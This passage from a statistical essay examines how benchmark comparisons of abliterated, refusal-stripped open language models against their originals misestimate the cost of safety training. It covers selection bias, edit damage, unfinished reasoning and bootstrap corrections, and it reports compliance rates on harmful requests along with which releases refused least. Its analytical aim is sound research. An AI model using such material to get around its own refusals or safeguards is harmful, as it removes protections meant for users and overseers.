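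| Benchmark | Original's score | Best change | Median change | Mean change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0 | 0.0 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −22.4 |
| BBH | 72.9 | +0.1 | −1.7 | −3.4 | −22.2 |
| GPQA | 38.9 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −8.1 |
| GSM8K | 82.0 | +1.4 | −1.2 | −6.9 | −28.8 |
| IFEval | 88.5 | +1.3 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −11.3 |
| HellaSwag | 58.6 | +1.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.2 | −2.0 | −5.7 | −7.0 | −17.2 |

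On MMLU-Pro, the best abliterated variant showed no loss and the worst lost 22.4 points, and both measurements are correct. Using the naive estimate, D − O, someone who cited only the best variant would conclude that safety training had no effect on ability, while someone who cited only the worst would conclude that it had raised the original model's score by 22.4 points.

The mean loss on MMLU-Pro is larger than the median because two variants account for about 62 per cent of the total loss. The maker of the worst one, OpenYourMind, says the method is meant for larger models and this version was a test. Excluding it reduces the mean loss from 5.4 points to 3.5. Excluding it would be sensible when advising people which model to download, but not when estimating the average loss per attempt, because failed experiments are already the attempts most likely to be missing from the data.

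The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of variant. OpenYourMind's model lost only 0.5 points on HellaSwag, so a tester who ran only that benchmark would have called it undamaged. The variant by coder3101 gained more on GSM8K than any other variant, but lost 16.9 points on Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm. Both are extreme results from about a hundred comparisons, so a maker advertising the gain or a critic advertising the loss would probably overstate the effect.

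A Reddit user had called one family of edited models "socially lobotomized", and Abliterlitics used the everyday tests, such as HellaSwag, to respond. Variants with clear damage lost 3.8 to 5.5 times as much on academic benchmarks as on everyday ones, and Abliterlitics considers the claim refuted. The results are evidence against a general loss of common sense, but multiple-choice questions about everyday situations are a poor test of how a model handles conversation. The 16.9-point drop on sarcasm also occurred in the family the user had criticized.

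Abliterlitics also counted how often each variant complied with 400 harmful requests. Across the ten abliterations, the rank correlation between compliance and MMLU-Pro score is about zero. If removing refusals restored ability that safety training had taken away, one might expect the variants that refused least to score best. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence against such a recovery, because damage from the edits could be hiding a small one.

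Divergence from the original model predicted damage better among the Gemma variants, which had not passed a common limit on divergence, than in Young's searches, where every selected version had. The rank correlation between the Gemma variants' divergence and their loss on MMLU-Pro is about 0.7. The three abliterations that would have met Young's limit lost 0.7 points on average, and the other seven lost 7.3. These figures are rough because there are only ten variants, but they suggest that a limit on divergence can exclude badly damaged models.

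The two adapters lost 0.1 and 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro. Their maker designed the first to permit only certain kinds of request, and it complied with 23.8 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 21.0 per cent for the original. Because it kept most of the refusals, its small loss is weak evidence of how removing them affects performance. An average over everything labelled "uncensored" would include models like this one.

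### Problems that a model never finishes

The variant by huihui-ai scored 66.9 per cent on GSM8K, 15.1 points below the original. Much of this loss came from problems it never answered. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before answering, and sometimes it repeats itself until it reaches the maximum length. This happened to huihui-ai's variant on 317 of the 1,319 problems and to the original on 100. Counting only the problems each model finished, the variant scored 88.0 per cent and the original 88.7, a difference of 0.7 points.

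The two results are connected by a simple formula:

overall score = share of problems finished × accuracy on finished problems.

The variant finished 76.0% of the problems and got 88.0% of those right, for an overall score of 66.9%. The original finished 92.4% and got 88.7% of those right, for an overall score of 82.0%. Three other variants lost between 10.5 and 28.8 points overall, but none lost more than 2.7 points on the problems they finished.

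On the problems each model finished, huihui-ai's variant scored 88.0 per cent and the original 88.7. Abliterlitics calls this accuracy the true measure of capability and concludes that huihui-ai's edit left the model's arithmetic intact. The scores don't support so strong a conclusion, because the two models finished different sets of problems. If the variant tended to get stuck on the harder ones, it was scored on an easier set than the original, and survivorship bias raised its score.

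The bias could be considerable. Suppose the variant failed to finish every problem that the original failed to finish, plus 217 others. If the original solved 70 per cent of those 217, or 152, then the other 929 of its 1,081 correct answers were among the 1,002 problems that both models finished. Its accuracy on those 1,002 would be 92.7 per cent, and the variant would be 4.7 points worse instead of 0.7. The 70 per cent is invented, and the real figure could be higher or lower. Comparing the models on the problems that both finished would show how large the bias is.

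Even if the arithmetic is intact, this variant gives no answer about a quarter of the time, so the 15.1-point loss is the better measure of its usefulness at that maximum length. A higher limit might let it finish more often. The smaller figure helps identify what the edit damaged, but becoming worse at stopping is also a loss of ability. In its overview of the results, Abliterlitics describes another variant's capability as "preserved", although that variant scored 10.5 points lower on GSM8K and 4.9 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

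### Eight releases compared with a fixed procedure

Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, using the same five benchmarks as for the 42 versions chosen by a fixed rule. The eight were made from five original models that Young had also edited. Published models, which may have gone through any amount of selection, can therefore be compared with versions whose selection is fully known. Each figure in the table is the average change over the five benchmarks, in percentage points.

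| Original | Published releases | Average of Young's four versions | Best of Young's four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.9 and −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.5 and −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | +0.1 and −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The published releases lost about 0.4 points on average, as did Young's versions of the same originals when each original is counted once per published release. Seven of the eight releases scored below the best of Young's four versions. If their makers had tried several versions and kept the one that did best on benchmarks like these, the releases should have scored closer to that best version. This small group therefore shows no sign that selection by benchmark score made the published models look better than a typical attempt.

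The evidence isn't strong, because several of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The makers may also have chosen which models to publish using benchmarks that Young did not run, or using refusals alone.

Young's testing method may also have hidden some damage. Young ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, so they could not get stuck in long chains of thought as huihui-ai's Gemma variant did. That cannot explain the whole contrast with the Abliterlitics results, because huihui-ai's variant also lost 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro, which Abliterlitics scored without letting the models reason first. The original models also differ in size. Gemma 4 12B has less than half as many parameters as most of the models in Young's table, and smaller models may be easier to damage.

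### Why did some releases refuse less?

The published releases refused far less than Young's versions, although both had lost about the same amount of ability. As measured by WildGuard, the model Young used to recognise refusals, the eight releases refused 6.4 per cent of the held-out harmful prompts on average, compared with 31.5 per cent for the 42 versions chosen by the fixed rule. Four of the eight refused less than Young's best version of the same original. For example, one release refused 1.4 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 14.0 for Young's best version, and another refused 0.7 per cent on Olmo-3.1-32B, compared with 10.8. All four releases stayed within one point of their originals on average benchmark performance.

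The makers may have accepted more divergence from the original model. Measured over full answers, the four releases had divergences of 0.085 to 0.151, while the best of Young's versions had 0.042 to 0.060. According to Young's records of one search on Qwen3.8-27B, doubling the permitted divergence would have reduced the lowest refusal count from 63 to 21 out of 100, but in another search on the same model it would not have changed the lowest count. A looser limit therefore probably explains some of the gap, but its effect depends heavily on the method.

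Skill is also a plausible explanation, since makers can use methods that Young did not test or adjust a model by hand. One release of Qwen3.8-27B suggests how large a gap can arise without a difference in skill. Its maker, heretic-org, used the same tool, method and default settings that Young used for one version. The published model refused 26.4 per cent of the held-out prompts, while Young's refused 40.4 per cent. Young's repeated searches had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so the difference between two searches has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or 13 points, and a gap of 14 could easily be chance.

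Publishing only the best of five such searches would probably explain only part of the gaps on Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, which were 12.6 and 10.1 points. Since M(5) is 1.16, the model from the best search would have a refusal rate about 11 points below the average. But that figure relies on the variation Young estimated on two small models, most of whose edited versions still refused more than 10 per cent of the prompts, and rates already close to zero have less room to vary. Young's comparison was also demanding, because it set each release against whichever of the four versions did best on the same held-out prompts.

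These explanations predict different results for a maker's next model. A maker who is skilled, or who tolerates more divergence, should do about as well again. A maker who released the luckiest of five searches would need five more to repeat the result. The releases alone can't show which of these happened, although their higher divergence suggests that a looser limit on divergence contributed.

Young is preparing a companion study that compares several tools and published releases on Qwen2.5 models. It will reuse the stored answers from the two Qwen2.5-32B releases in the table, so it won't independently check how often those two refuse.

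### A claim of no refusals

Makers' claims are usually hard to check because testers use different questions and settings. Abliterlitics does not compare its divergence figures with those on model cards for this reason. For heretic-org's model, refusals can be roughly compared. Its card reported no refusals on the 100 search prompts, while Young found that the published model refused 26.4 per cent of the held-out prompts.

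The unedited Qwen3.8-27B refused 98 of the search prompts but only 89.9 per cent of the held-out ones, so the gap isn't simply due to the held-out prompts provoking more refusals. The switch from counting stock phrases to using WildGuard doesn't obviously explain it either. Across the eight published releases, stock phrases appeared in 22.9 per cent of the full answers, but WildGuard classified only 6.4 per cent as refusals, so the switch should have lowered the rate unless this model was unusual.

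The winner's curse must account for some of the difference, because the maker's tool chose this version from 60 by its refusals on those same prompts, but it can't account for all of it. If all 60 versions truly refused 26.4 per cent of such prompts and their sampling errors were independent, a count on 100 prompts would have a standard error of 4.4, and the lowest of the 60 counts would be about 16, not zero. The rest is more likely due to the edit working better on the kind of prompt used in the search. The model would then have a real advantage on similar requests but not on harmful requests in general.

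### One maker's results on different models

Several tests of huihui-ai's work show that popularity doesn't guarantee consistent results. The forum author who tested its popular Qwen3.5-27B derivative found that the MMLU score fell from 84.4 to 83.8 per cent, while the score on one version of TruthfulQA fell from 58.3 to 51.4. Within MMLU, the model lost 1.4 points in the humanities but gained 0.5 in a group of miscellaneous subjects.

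The drop on MMLU is small but may well be real, though the forum author wondered whether it was noise. If each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, as in Young's 2025 comparison, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25 points. The unrounded drop of 0.66 points is more than twice that. The drop on TruthfulQA is much larger, at 6.9 points. Arditi and colleagues also found losses on TruthfulQA in other models, though none in their published table exceeds 3.5 points.

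Young tested the same maker's edits of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B and measured average losses of 0.9 and 0.7 points over five benchmarks. Abliterlitics tested the maker's edit of Gemma 4 12B and measured losses of 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 14.3 on TruthfulQA. Someone who tested only the popular Qwen3.5 model would have underestimated the losses in the Gemma model. The testers used different benchmarks and settings, so the comparison is loose, but each model seems to need its own test, whatever its maker's reputation.

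Edits that researchers make themselves are a useful comparison because nobody has filtered them by popularity. In Young's 2025 comparison of four tools, two lowered GSM8K scores by an average of only 0.28 and 0.13 points, far less than the error in a single score on that benchmark. But the same comparison included the loss of 18.81 points, so large losses can also occur when a researcher makes the edits and reports all the results.

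Young also found that, across eight models edited with a third tool, those that diverged most from their originals tended to keep the most refusals, with a correlation of 0.87. The more likely explanation seems to be that some originals are harder to edit, which is another reason to compare makers only on derivatives of the same original. Young interprets the correlation as a trade-off between divergence and refusals, but in a trade-off, models that diverged more should keep fewer refusals.

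### Errors in files and test software

A retest can itself go wrong. The part of a measured difference that comes from such mistakes is

error in the derivative's score − error in the original's score.

A mistake that lowers the original and edited models' scores equally cancels out when the two are compared, but one that affects only one score looks just like damage or improvement from the edit.

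Six of the twelve published Gemma derivatives had faulty configuration files, which Abliterlitics had to repair before the models would run. The repairs did not change the weights. A tester who skipped every model that failed to load would have dropped half the sample because of packaging errors, which may or may not go along with careless editing.

The maker of the two adapters also offered complete models with the adapters already merged in, but the adapters' changes were so small that rounding erased most of them when the merged weights were saved. Abliterlitics therefore applied the adapters separately. A test of the merged files would have found almost no loss of ability because those files were very close to the original model.

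Young had the opposite problem with five edited copies of Gemma-2-27B. The software that saved them left out a setting that affects the model's calculations. When Young first rechecked the saved copies, their divergence from the original was between 0.40 and 0.49, although the search had recorded less than 0.1 for each. After Young restored the setting, the divergence fell to between 0.07 and 0.11. Anyone who had benchmarked the faulty copies might have attributed the effects of the missing setting to abliteration.

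Other errors arise during testing. When Abliterlitics first ran GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt, 92 per cent of the responses were empty because the examples sent the model into loops. Young's copy of the testing software removed the first word of every program that a model wrote for MBPP, so the models scored zero. If Young had not noticed, every derivative would have matched its original on that benchmark, so the naive estimate would have been zero.

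Comparing scores from different tests is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. Abliterlitics did not let the models reason before answering multiple-choice questions, and warns that this puts its scores about 25 points below those Google publishes. Comparing a derivative's retested score with Google's score for the original would therefore show a loss of about 25 points even if the derivative were an exact copy. Young found a milder version of this problem. The unedited Qwen3.8-27B had run on different software from its derivatives without any warning, so Young repeated that test.

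Scores can vary between runs even when the tests are run correctly. When Abliterlitics repeated the multiple-choice tests on the two adapters, scores changed by up to half a point. The three best abliterations on MMLU-Pro differ by only 0.2 points, so their order could easily change in another run.

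## In which direction is the estimated cost of safety training biased?

The estimate can be biased in either direction. Choosing high-scoring derivatives inflates it, because high scorers tend to be lucky or to have advantages unrelated to refusals. Damage from removing the refusals lowers it. These two errors can cancel, so a derivative that scores the same as its original doesn't show that safety training had no cost.

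### Five parts of one difference

The naive estimate is the derivative's score minus the original's, and it has five parts:

D − O = tax recovered − edit damage + extra training + benchmark-specific gains + luck.

The table describes each part and shows what happens to it when makers publish only their highest-scoring model, and when someone then retests that model on new questions.

| Part | Meaning | Effect of picking the highest scorer | On new questions |
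|---|---|---|---|
| Tax recovered | Ability lost to safety training that returns with the removal of refusals | Rises, if versions recover different amounts | Remains |
| Edit damage | Ability lost through the removal itself | Falls | Remains |
| Extra training | Ability gained from added data or from merging | Rises | Remains |
| Benchmark-specific gains | Extra points without more of the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure | Rise | Leaked answers stop helping, but other gains may remain |
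| Luck | Chance in the derivative's score minus chance in the original's | Rises | Averages zero |

Only the tax recovered belongs in an estimate of the alignment tax, and it may be less than the whole tax. The error in the naive estimate is therefore

(D − O) − tax = extra training + benchmark-specific gains + luck − edit damage − tax not recovered.

Nobody knows how much of the tax a typical edit recovers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on safety answers with and without the sentence that states the refusal. Neither group did consistently better on six benchmarks of general ability. This hints that learning to state refusals does little to lower scores, so if safety training does lower them, the cause may be something that an edit aimed at refusals leaves in place. There may also be little tax to recover. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses the hypothesis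 that some kinds of later training change refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning. It finds compatible evidence in selected models, but cautions that this doesn't show reasoning is unchanged in general.

A gain can be specific to a benchmark even if no answers leaked. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* reports that 15 of 23 altered copies of a Google model beat the original on GSM8K, and that abliteration shortens the model's reasoning. The copies may have scored higher because they finished within the length limit more often. If so, they would show the same gain on new arithmetic problems with the same limit, and a tester would have to raise the limit to find out whether their arithmetic had improved. Luck could also explain the result, because all 23 comparisons use the same score for the original, and if that score was low by chance, most of the copies would look better.

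The split relies on the tester having run both models the same way, and new questions wouldn't reveal a fault that affected only one of them. Fafuła, for example, discarded a run because the edited Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions in the prompt.

### Edit damage

All edits of the same original model start with the same alignment tax, but the damage they do can differ. Large differences between their scores are therefore a sign of edit damage. Young's control edit of Gemma-4-31B, for example, lost almost 20 points more than the average ordinary edit of the same model. The tax can't explain that gap unless the ordinary edits recovered that much more of the performance lost to safety training, which is hard to believe.

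The apparent size of the damage depends on how the tester scores the answers. One copy in *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* scored 60.4 per cent on GSM8K under strict scoring, which requires a particular answer format, and 81.0 per cent under more flexible scoring. That copy could still do much of the arithmetic but had become worse at putting its answers in the required format.

Removing refusals may unavoidably do some damage if a model uses the same internal features to refuse and to reason. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tests four reasoning models before and after removing their refusals, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. The edited models generally did worse, and the paper suggests that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by over three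 percentage points.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that safety training lowered a model's score on some benchmark by 0.5 points, and that every edit restores all 0.5. Damage from the edit averages 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between versions, and luck has a standard deviation of 1.0. A maker tries ten versions and publishes the one with the highest score. There is no extra training and no contamination.

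The average version scores 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 points relative to the original. The measured differences have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.0²) = 1.80, so the best of ten is above the average by 1.54 × 1.80, or about 2.8 points. The published version's measured score is therefore about 1.3 points above the original's, and a reader who attributed this difference to safety training would conclude that it lowered the score by more than twice as much as it did.

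If edit damage and luck are independent and normally distributed, the winner's lead divides between them in proportion to their variances, as it did between ability and luck. The variance is 2.25 for edit damage and 1 for luck, so about 1.9 points of the lead come from below-average damage and about 0.9 from luck. Only the luck disappears on new questions, so the published version shows about +0.4 on them, close to the true tax of 0.5.

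If the maker had published all ten versions, their average on a retest would have been −1.5, and safety training would have appeared to help. Selection made the estimate more accurate here because the winner had almost no edit damage. Choosing by score is a good way to find a version with little damage, even though the winning score is a poor measure of that version's ability. Berman and colleagues similarly found, in simulations of commercial experiments, that when the options really differed, picking the one with the highest measured value led to the least regret, but that value was often a poor estimate of the winner's true value.

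The benefit of selection depends on how many versions the maker tries. The table uses the same invented numbers, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Versions tried | Winner's edit damage | Winner's luck | Published difference | Difference on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| 20 | −0.3 | 1.0 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
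| 100 | −1.1 | 1.4 | +3.0 | +1.6 |

With three versions, the published difference is almost zero, although the tax is 0.5 points and the edit lowered the winner's score by 0.9. Much larger errors can also cancel, since a recovered tax of 3 points, edit damage of 4 and luck of 1 would give a difference of zero.

When the maker tries 20 or more versions, the winner's edit damage is negative, meaning the edit improved the model. This happens because the normal distribution implies that about 9 per cent of edits improve the model. If no edit can improve a model, the retested difference approaches 0.5 as the maker tries more versions, but on average never exceeds 0.5.

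### When most of the damage is in a few versions

The damage from real edits probably isn't normally distributed. In both Young's and Abliterlitics' tests, the worst losses were much larger than the best gains. A few badly damaged versions can raise both the average damage and its spread without adding any very good versions for the maker to choose from.

Suppose that nine of the ten versions lose 1.5 points to the edit and the tenth loses 6.5. The average damage is still 2.0 and the standard deviation is still 1.5, but the winner is the luckiest of nine equally damaged versions. Luck adds about 1.5 points to its score on average, so its published difference is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 = +0.5. This equals the true tax because the luck cancels the damage. On new questions, the difference falls to −1.0. Retesting therefore measures the derivative's ability more accurately but makes the estimate of the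 tax worse.

Hu and Tang saw this problem in their experiments on models that rewrite their own instructions. They chose the best rewrite on one set of questions and checked how much of its lead remained on others. The formula based on a normal distribution predicted the remaining share with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034. The normal formula overestimated the remaining share when effects were unusually spread out, and some of the rewrites had performed very badly.

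### How much does a retest help?

Luck can make a harmful change look beneficial. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions for a model by trying many versions on a fixed set of questions. With 16 arithmetic questions, the winning instructions appeared to raise accuracy by 6.2 points, but they lowered it by 0.9 points on held-out questions. A maker who chose among edits using so few questions could easily publish a damaged model as an improvement.

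A retest corrects such results on average, but any single retest is still affected by luck. When Hu and Tang used 64 fresh questions to remeasure their self-improving systems' gains, the average bias disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points would still be far larger than most of the differences between uncensored derivatives and their originals. Xu and colleagues simulated leaderboards that used half of the questions to pick the winner and the other half to score it. The remaining bias was only 0.06 points, but individual scores were less accurate than with their own resampling correction. In the invented example, a single retest with a luck spread of 1.0 could easily show −0.5 or +1.5 instead of +0.4.

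### Extra training

Selection distorts the estimate much more when makers also train their models further. Suppose each of the ten versions gains 2.0 points from extra mathematics training. The published difference rises from +1.3 to +3.3, and the retested difference from +0.4 to +2.4. Retesting on new questions can't remove the gain, because the model really is better at mathematics. But the original model could have gained the same 2.0 points from the same training while still refusing harmful requests.

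The error grows if the training works better for some versions than for others. If the gains average 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 2.0, the winner's gain from extra training is about 4.3 points. The published difference is about +4.6, and a retest removes only 0.6 points of that. Selection also becomes worse at avoiding damage, because a version with a damaging edit can still win if its extra training worked well. The winner's edit damage is 0.7 points, compared with 0.1 when the maker added no training.

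Gains of this size occur. Kahana and colleagues found a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned for mathematics, that scored 89.0 per cent on GSM8K, up from 83.5. They found it by searching hundreds of models, so part of the 5.5-point gain may be luck. If its maker had also removed the refusals, someone using the naive estimate could have attributed the whole gain to the absence of safety training. Labonne's NeuralDaredevil has the same problem, because its advantage over Meta's model came from the merge it was built on.

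### Other ways of choosing models

Some makers don't use benchmark scores to choose which versions to publish. If makers publish every version, the naive estimate has no selection bias, but it still includes the full average damage from editing. In the invented example, the estimate is −1.5, 2 points too low. Publishing more versions makes the results more representative of uncensored derivatives, but it can also move them further from the alignment tax.

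Makers who keep the version with the fewest refusals, as the removal tools do, may favour heavier edits. Suppose refusing less has a correlation of −0.3 with ability across the versions. The version that refuses least out of ten will then be 0.3 × 1.54 × 1.5, or about 0.7 points, worse than average, and its difference from the original will be −2.2 points. A retest gives the same result because the version wasn't chosen for a lucky benchmark score.

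The bias can reverse direction on a benchmark that contains harmless but sensitive-sounding questions. Young found that 41 of the 42 edited versions refused significantly fewer harmless prompts than their originals. A version that refuses less can score higher on these questions just by answering more of them. Part of that gain is a real recovery of the alignment tax.

The effect of popularity is harder to predict, because people may choose a version for its advertised scores or mainly for its good documentation. Suppose that, in the invented example, popularity has a correlation of 0.3 with the published difference. The most popular of ten versions will then have a published difference of about −0.7, which falls to about −0.9 on new questions.

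*Learning From the Best* compares the top 10 per cent of models with the bottom 80 per cent, once by downloads and once by likes, and reports contrasting patterns for compressed models. A researcher who samples the most downloaded derivatives may therefore study different models from one who samples the most liked.

The table applies each rule to the invented example, where the true tax is 0.5 points. The effects of choosing by refusals and by popularity depend on the assumed correlations.

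| Derivative studied | Effect of selection on the estimate | Published difference | On new questions | Bias as published | Bias on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all versions | None | −1.5 | −1.5 | Too low | Too low |
| Highest score of ten | Up | +1.3 | +0.4 | Too high | Slightly too low |
| Fewest refusals of ten | Probably down | −2.2 | −2.2 | Too low | Too low |
| Most popular of ten | Probably up | −0.7 | −0.9 | Too low | Too low |
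| Highest score of ten, with extra training | Up | +3.3 | +2.4 | Too high | Too high |

### Why removing selection bias is not enough

Suppose that every maker published every version, nobody added training, and testers had an unlimited supply of new questions. The average difference between derivatives and their originals would then be

average of D − O = average tax recovered − average edit damage.

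The score difference between a derivative and its original combines two unknown amounts, the performance lost to safety training that the edit recovers and the damage the edit does. Testing more derivatives measures this difference more precisely but doesn't separate the two amounts. Young's 42 versions lost about half a point on average. The edits could have recovered nothing and done half a point of damage, or recovered 2 points and done 2.5 points of damage.

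A half-point drop after editing could mean that the edits damaged the models, but it would also appear if safety training had improved the originals by half a point and the edits had only undone that gain. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.0 per cent on a set of usefulness benchmarks after an added stage of training on safety reasoning, compared with 63.7 per cent without that stage. The model with the added stage had more training overall, however, so the safety content may not explain the gain.

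*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax by comparing a model before and after safety training. The results of such experiments vary too much between training methods to provide a value for the equation when it is applied to another developer's model. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports losses mostly within 1 per cent, and at most 2.67 per cent, for a method designed to protect general ability, but significant losses in mathematics and programming for most of the other methods it tested. The results also vary with the training data. In *Safety Tax*, a dataset of direct refusals reduced harmful answers about twice as much as a dataset called SafeChain, but it also reduced reasoning accuracy more.

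The alternative is to estimate the damage from editing separately. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares six models with copies edited to suppress refusal and with copies given a similar edit in a random direction, which serves as a kind of placebo. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the refusal edits lowered scores by 0.1 points on average, and the random edits raised them by 0.1. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, which lost 2.1 points after the refusal edit but gained 0.1 after the random one.

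The random edit should damage the model without recovering any of the tax, but it may do less damage than the refusal edit because a random direction may carry little that the model uses. Subtracting its effect therefore may not isolate the recovered tax. The 2.2-point gap between the two Qwen3-32B copies could come from damage specific to the refusal direction, from the loss of a benefit of safety training or from chance. The test roughly estimates the damage from disturbing the weights at all, but it can't separate the other effects.

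Fafuła tried to rule out any recovery by choosing a task the original models never refused. They made all 10,800 predictions about share prices, so Fafuła concluded that any change in the edited models must be a side effect of the edit. The edited models predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at the task, and the edited ones still followed the required format, so Fafuła argues that the edit had changed the models' inclinations but not reduced their abilities.

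These changes aren't necessarily side effects. Safety training could have made the originals more cautious about share prices even though they never refused to predict them, and the edit could have undone some of that caution. In reply to a similar objection, Fafuła argues that a general loosening should have made both models more confident, whereas Gemma became slightly less confident and Qwen became more confident. But Google and Alibaba trained their models differently, so undoing part of that training could affect them differently. Comparison with the counterfactual model would settle the question for either family. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) asks developers to give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models.

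## How can the cost be estimated without this bias?

The most direct way to measure the alignment tax is to train two models from the same starting point, one with safety data and one without, and compare them on questions that neither has seen. This is expensive, so researchers will probably go on testing published derivatives as well. Most of the errors in those tests can be corrected, but several of the corrections require data that model makers seldom publish.

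### Removing luck from the winner's score

The simplest way to correct for luck is to score the chosen derivative and its original again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Anyone can do this without the maker's help. But someone with only one fixed benchmark has to split it, which leaves fewer questions for choosing a version and fewer for scoring it.

Xu and colleagues use every question for both purposes and then estimate how much luck the top score contains. Their method is a *bootstrap*, which estimates the error in a result by repeatedly resampling the data behind it. It needs a table showing how each model did on each of the benchmark's N questions, and works as follows:

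1. Draw m questions at random, allowing repeats, where m is smaller than N. For a benchmark of 500 questions, Xu and colleagues draw 268.
2. Score every model on the drawn questions and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn questions and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller set of questions involves more luck.
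6. Subtract the result from the top score on the full benchmark.

The full benchmark stands in for all possible questions, so the luck in each resample is known exactly. Drawing all N questions each time would make the correction too small. Even if two models are equally able, one will be slightly ahead on the full benchmark, and in large resamples that lead is counted as real. In smaller resamples, random variation is much larger than the lead.

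On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two systems shared the top score of 79.2 per cent. The correction lowered that score by 0.9 points to 78.3. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was on a benchmark of only 50 questions.

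Xu and colleagues checked the method 200 times on each benchmark by choosing a winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the mean error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation where they knew the true abilities, it reduced the error from 1.41 points to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for resampling all N questions and 1.10 for *empirical Bayes*, which pulls every score towards the average.

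The size of the correction depends on m, and the theory doesn't give a single right value for m. On SWE-bench Verified, the smallest m that Xu and colleagues tried gave a top correction about 70 per cent larger than their usual choice did. The method can also overcorrect when one model is clearly the best. In a simulated contest between two models 10 points apart, luck added less than 0.01 points to the winner's score, but the method subtracted about 0.18.

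A more serious limit for uncensored derivatives is that the method can't correct for unpublished versions. In the earlier example of ten equally able versions, luck added about 1.2 points to the best score. The bootstrap could estimate that amount from all ten versions' answers. From the answers of only two, it would estimate about 0.5 points, and from the published version alone it couldn't produce an estimate, because there would be no ranking to repeat.

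### Can model cards support other corrections?

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed another approach, called *inference on winners*. It calculates a range for the winner's true value that allows for its having been chosen as the best. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple test of this kind for independent results. The test uses each version's *p-value*, the probability of an apparent gain at least as large as the one observed if the version were no better than its original. The winner's gain is significant at the 5 per cent level if its p-value is no more than 5 per cent of the runner-up's.

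Suppose the winner has a p-value of 0.01 and the runner-up 0.04. A p-value of 0.01 would be convincing if the winner were the only version, but with this runner-up the winner would need 0.002 or less. The paper notes that this requirement can be stringent. When the top two results are close, the winner's confidence interval can also be extremely wide. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey addressed this problem with a hybrid method.

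A reader can't apply the test to a model card that omits the runner-up's result. Even with that result, the simple version of the test doesn't quite fit, because models edited from the same original share most of the chance effects on their results. The paper extends the approach to many kinds of correlated data, but using the extension requires an estimate of the correlation.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, account for unpublished results. They assume that a result's chance of publication depends on the result itself, and they estimate how strongly from the published results. One of their methods uses replications. Suppose researchers retested many derivatives on fresh sets of questions as large as the makers' own. If publication didn't depend on the score, a published 1-point gain followed by a 1-point loss on the retest would be as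 common as a published 1-point loss followed by a 1-point gain. If the first pattern were three times as common, makers would be three times as likely to publish an apparent 1-point gain as an apparent 1-point loss.

Andrews and Kasy used large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology to estimate that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. A similar project for uncensored derivatives would need new test questions. Young and Abliterlitics retested models on public benchmarks, so the same chance errors may affect both their scores and the scores that makers saw.

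Their other method needs only the published estimates and standard errors. If there were no selection, imprecise studies would show the same spread of results as precise ones, with extra noise added. Departures from this pattern reveal selection. But the method works only if the standard errors vary and are unrelated to the true effects. Makers who all run GSM8K get nearly the same standard error. Combining GSM8K with MMLU would add variation, but edits may damage arithmetic and general knowledge differently, which would violate the second condition.

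Neither method can show how many versions are missing. The published results would look the same whether makers released 60 per cent of the versions that improved and 20 per cent of those that got worse, or 6 per cent and 2 per cent. Makers may also choose which versions to release by how often they refuse requests, in which case a statistical model that assumes selection by benchmark score would be wrong.

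The model cards discussed so far don't contain enough data for any of these corrections. Labonne's cards give no margins of error, and the search records that accompany some uploads list refusals and divergence for the discarded versions, but not their benchmark answers. Makers could easily fix this by publishing each finished version's answer to every benchmark question, along with the number of versions they tried.

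### Accounting for unpublished versions

A researcher can avoid missing unpublished versions by editing the models directly instead of downloading edited ones. Before starting, the researcher should decide on the original models, the editing methods, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a version from each run. Young set the selection rule in advance. A log of every trial then shows whether anyone changed the plan after seeing the results. The average should include versions that fail.

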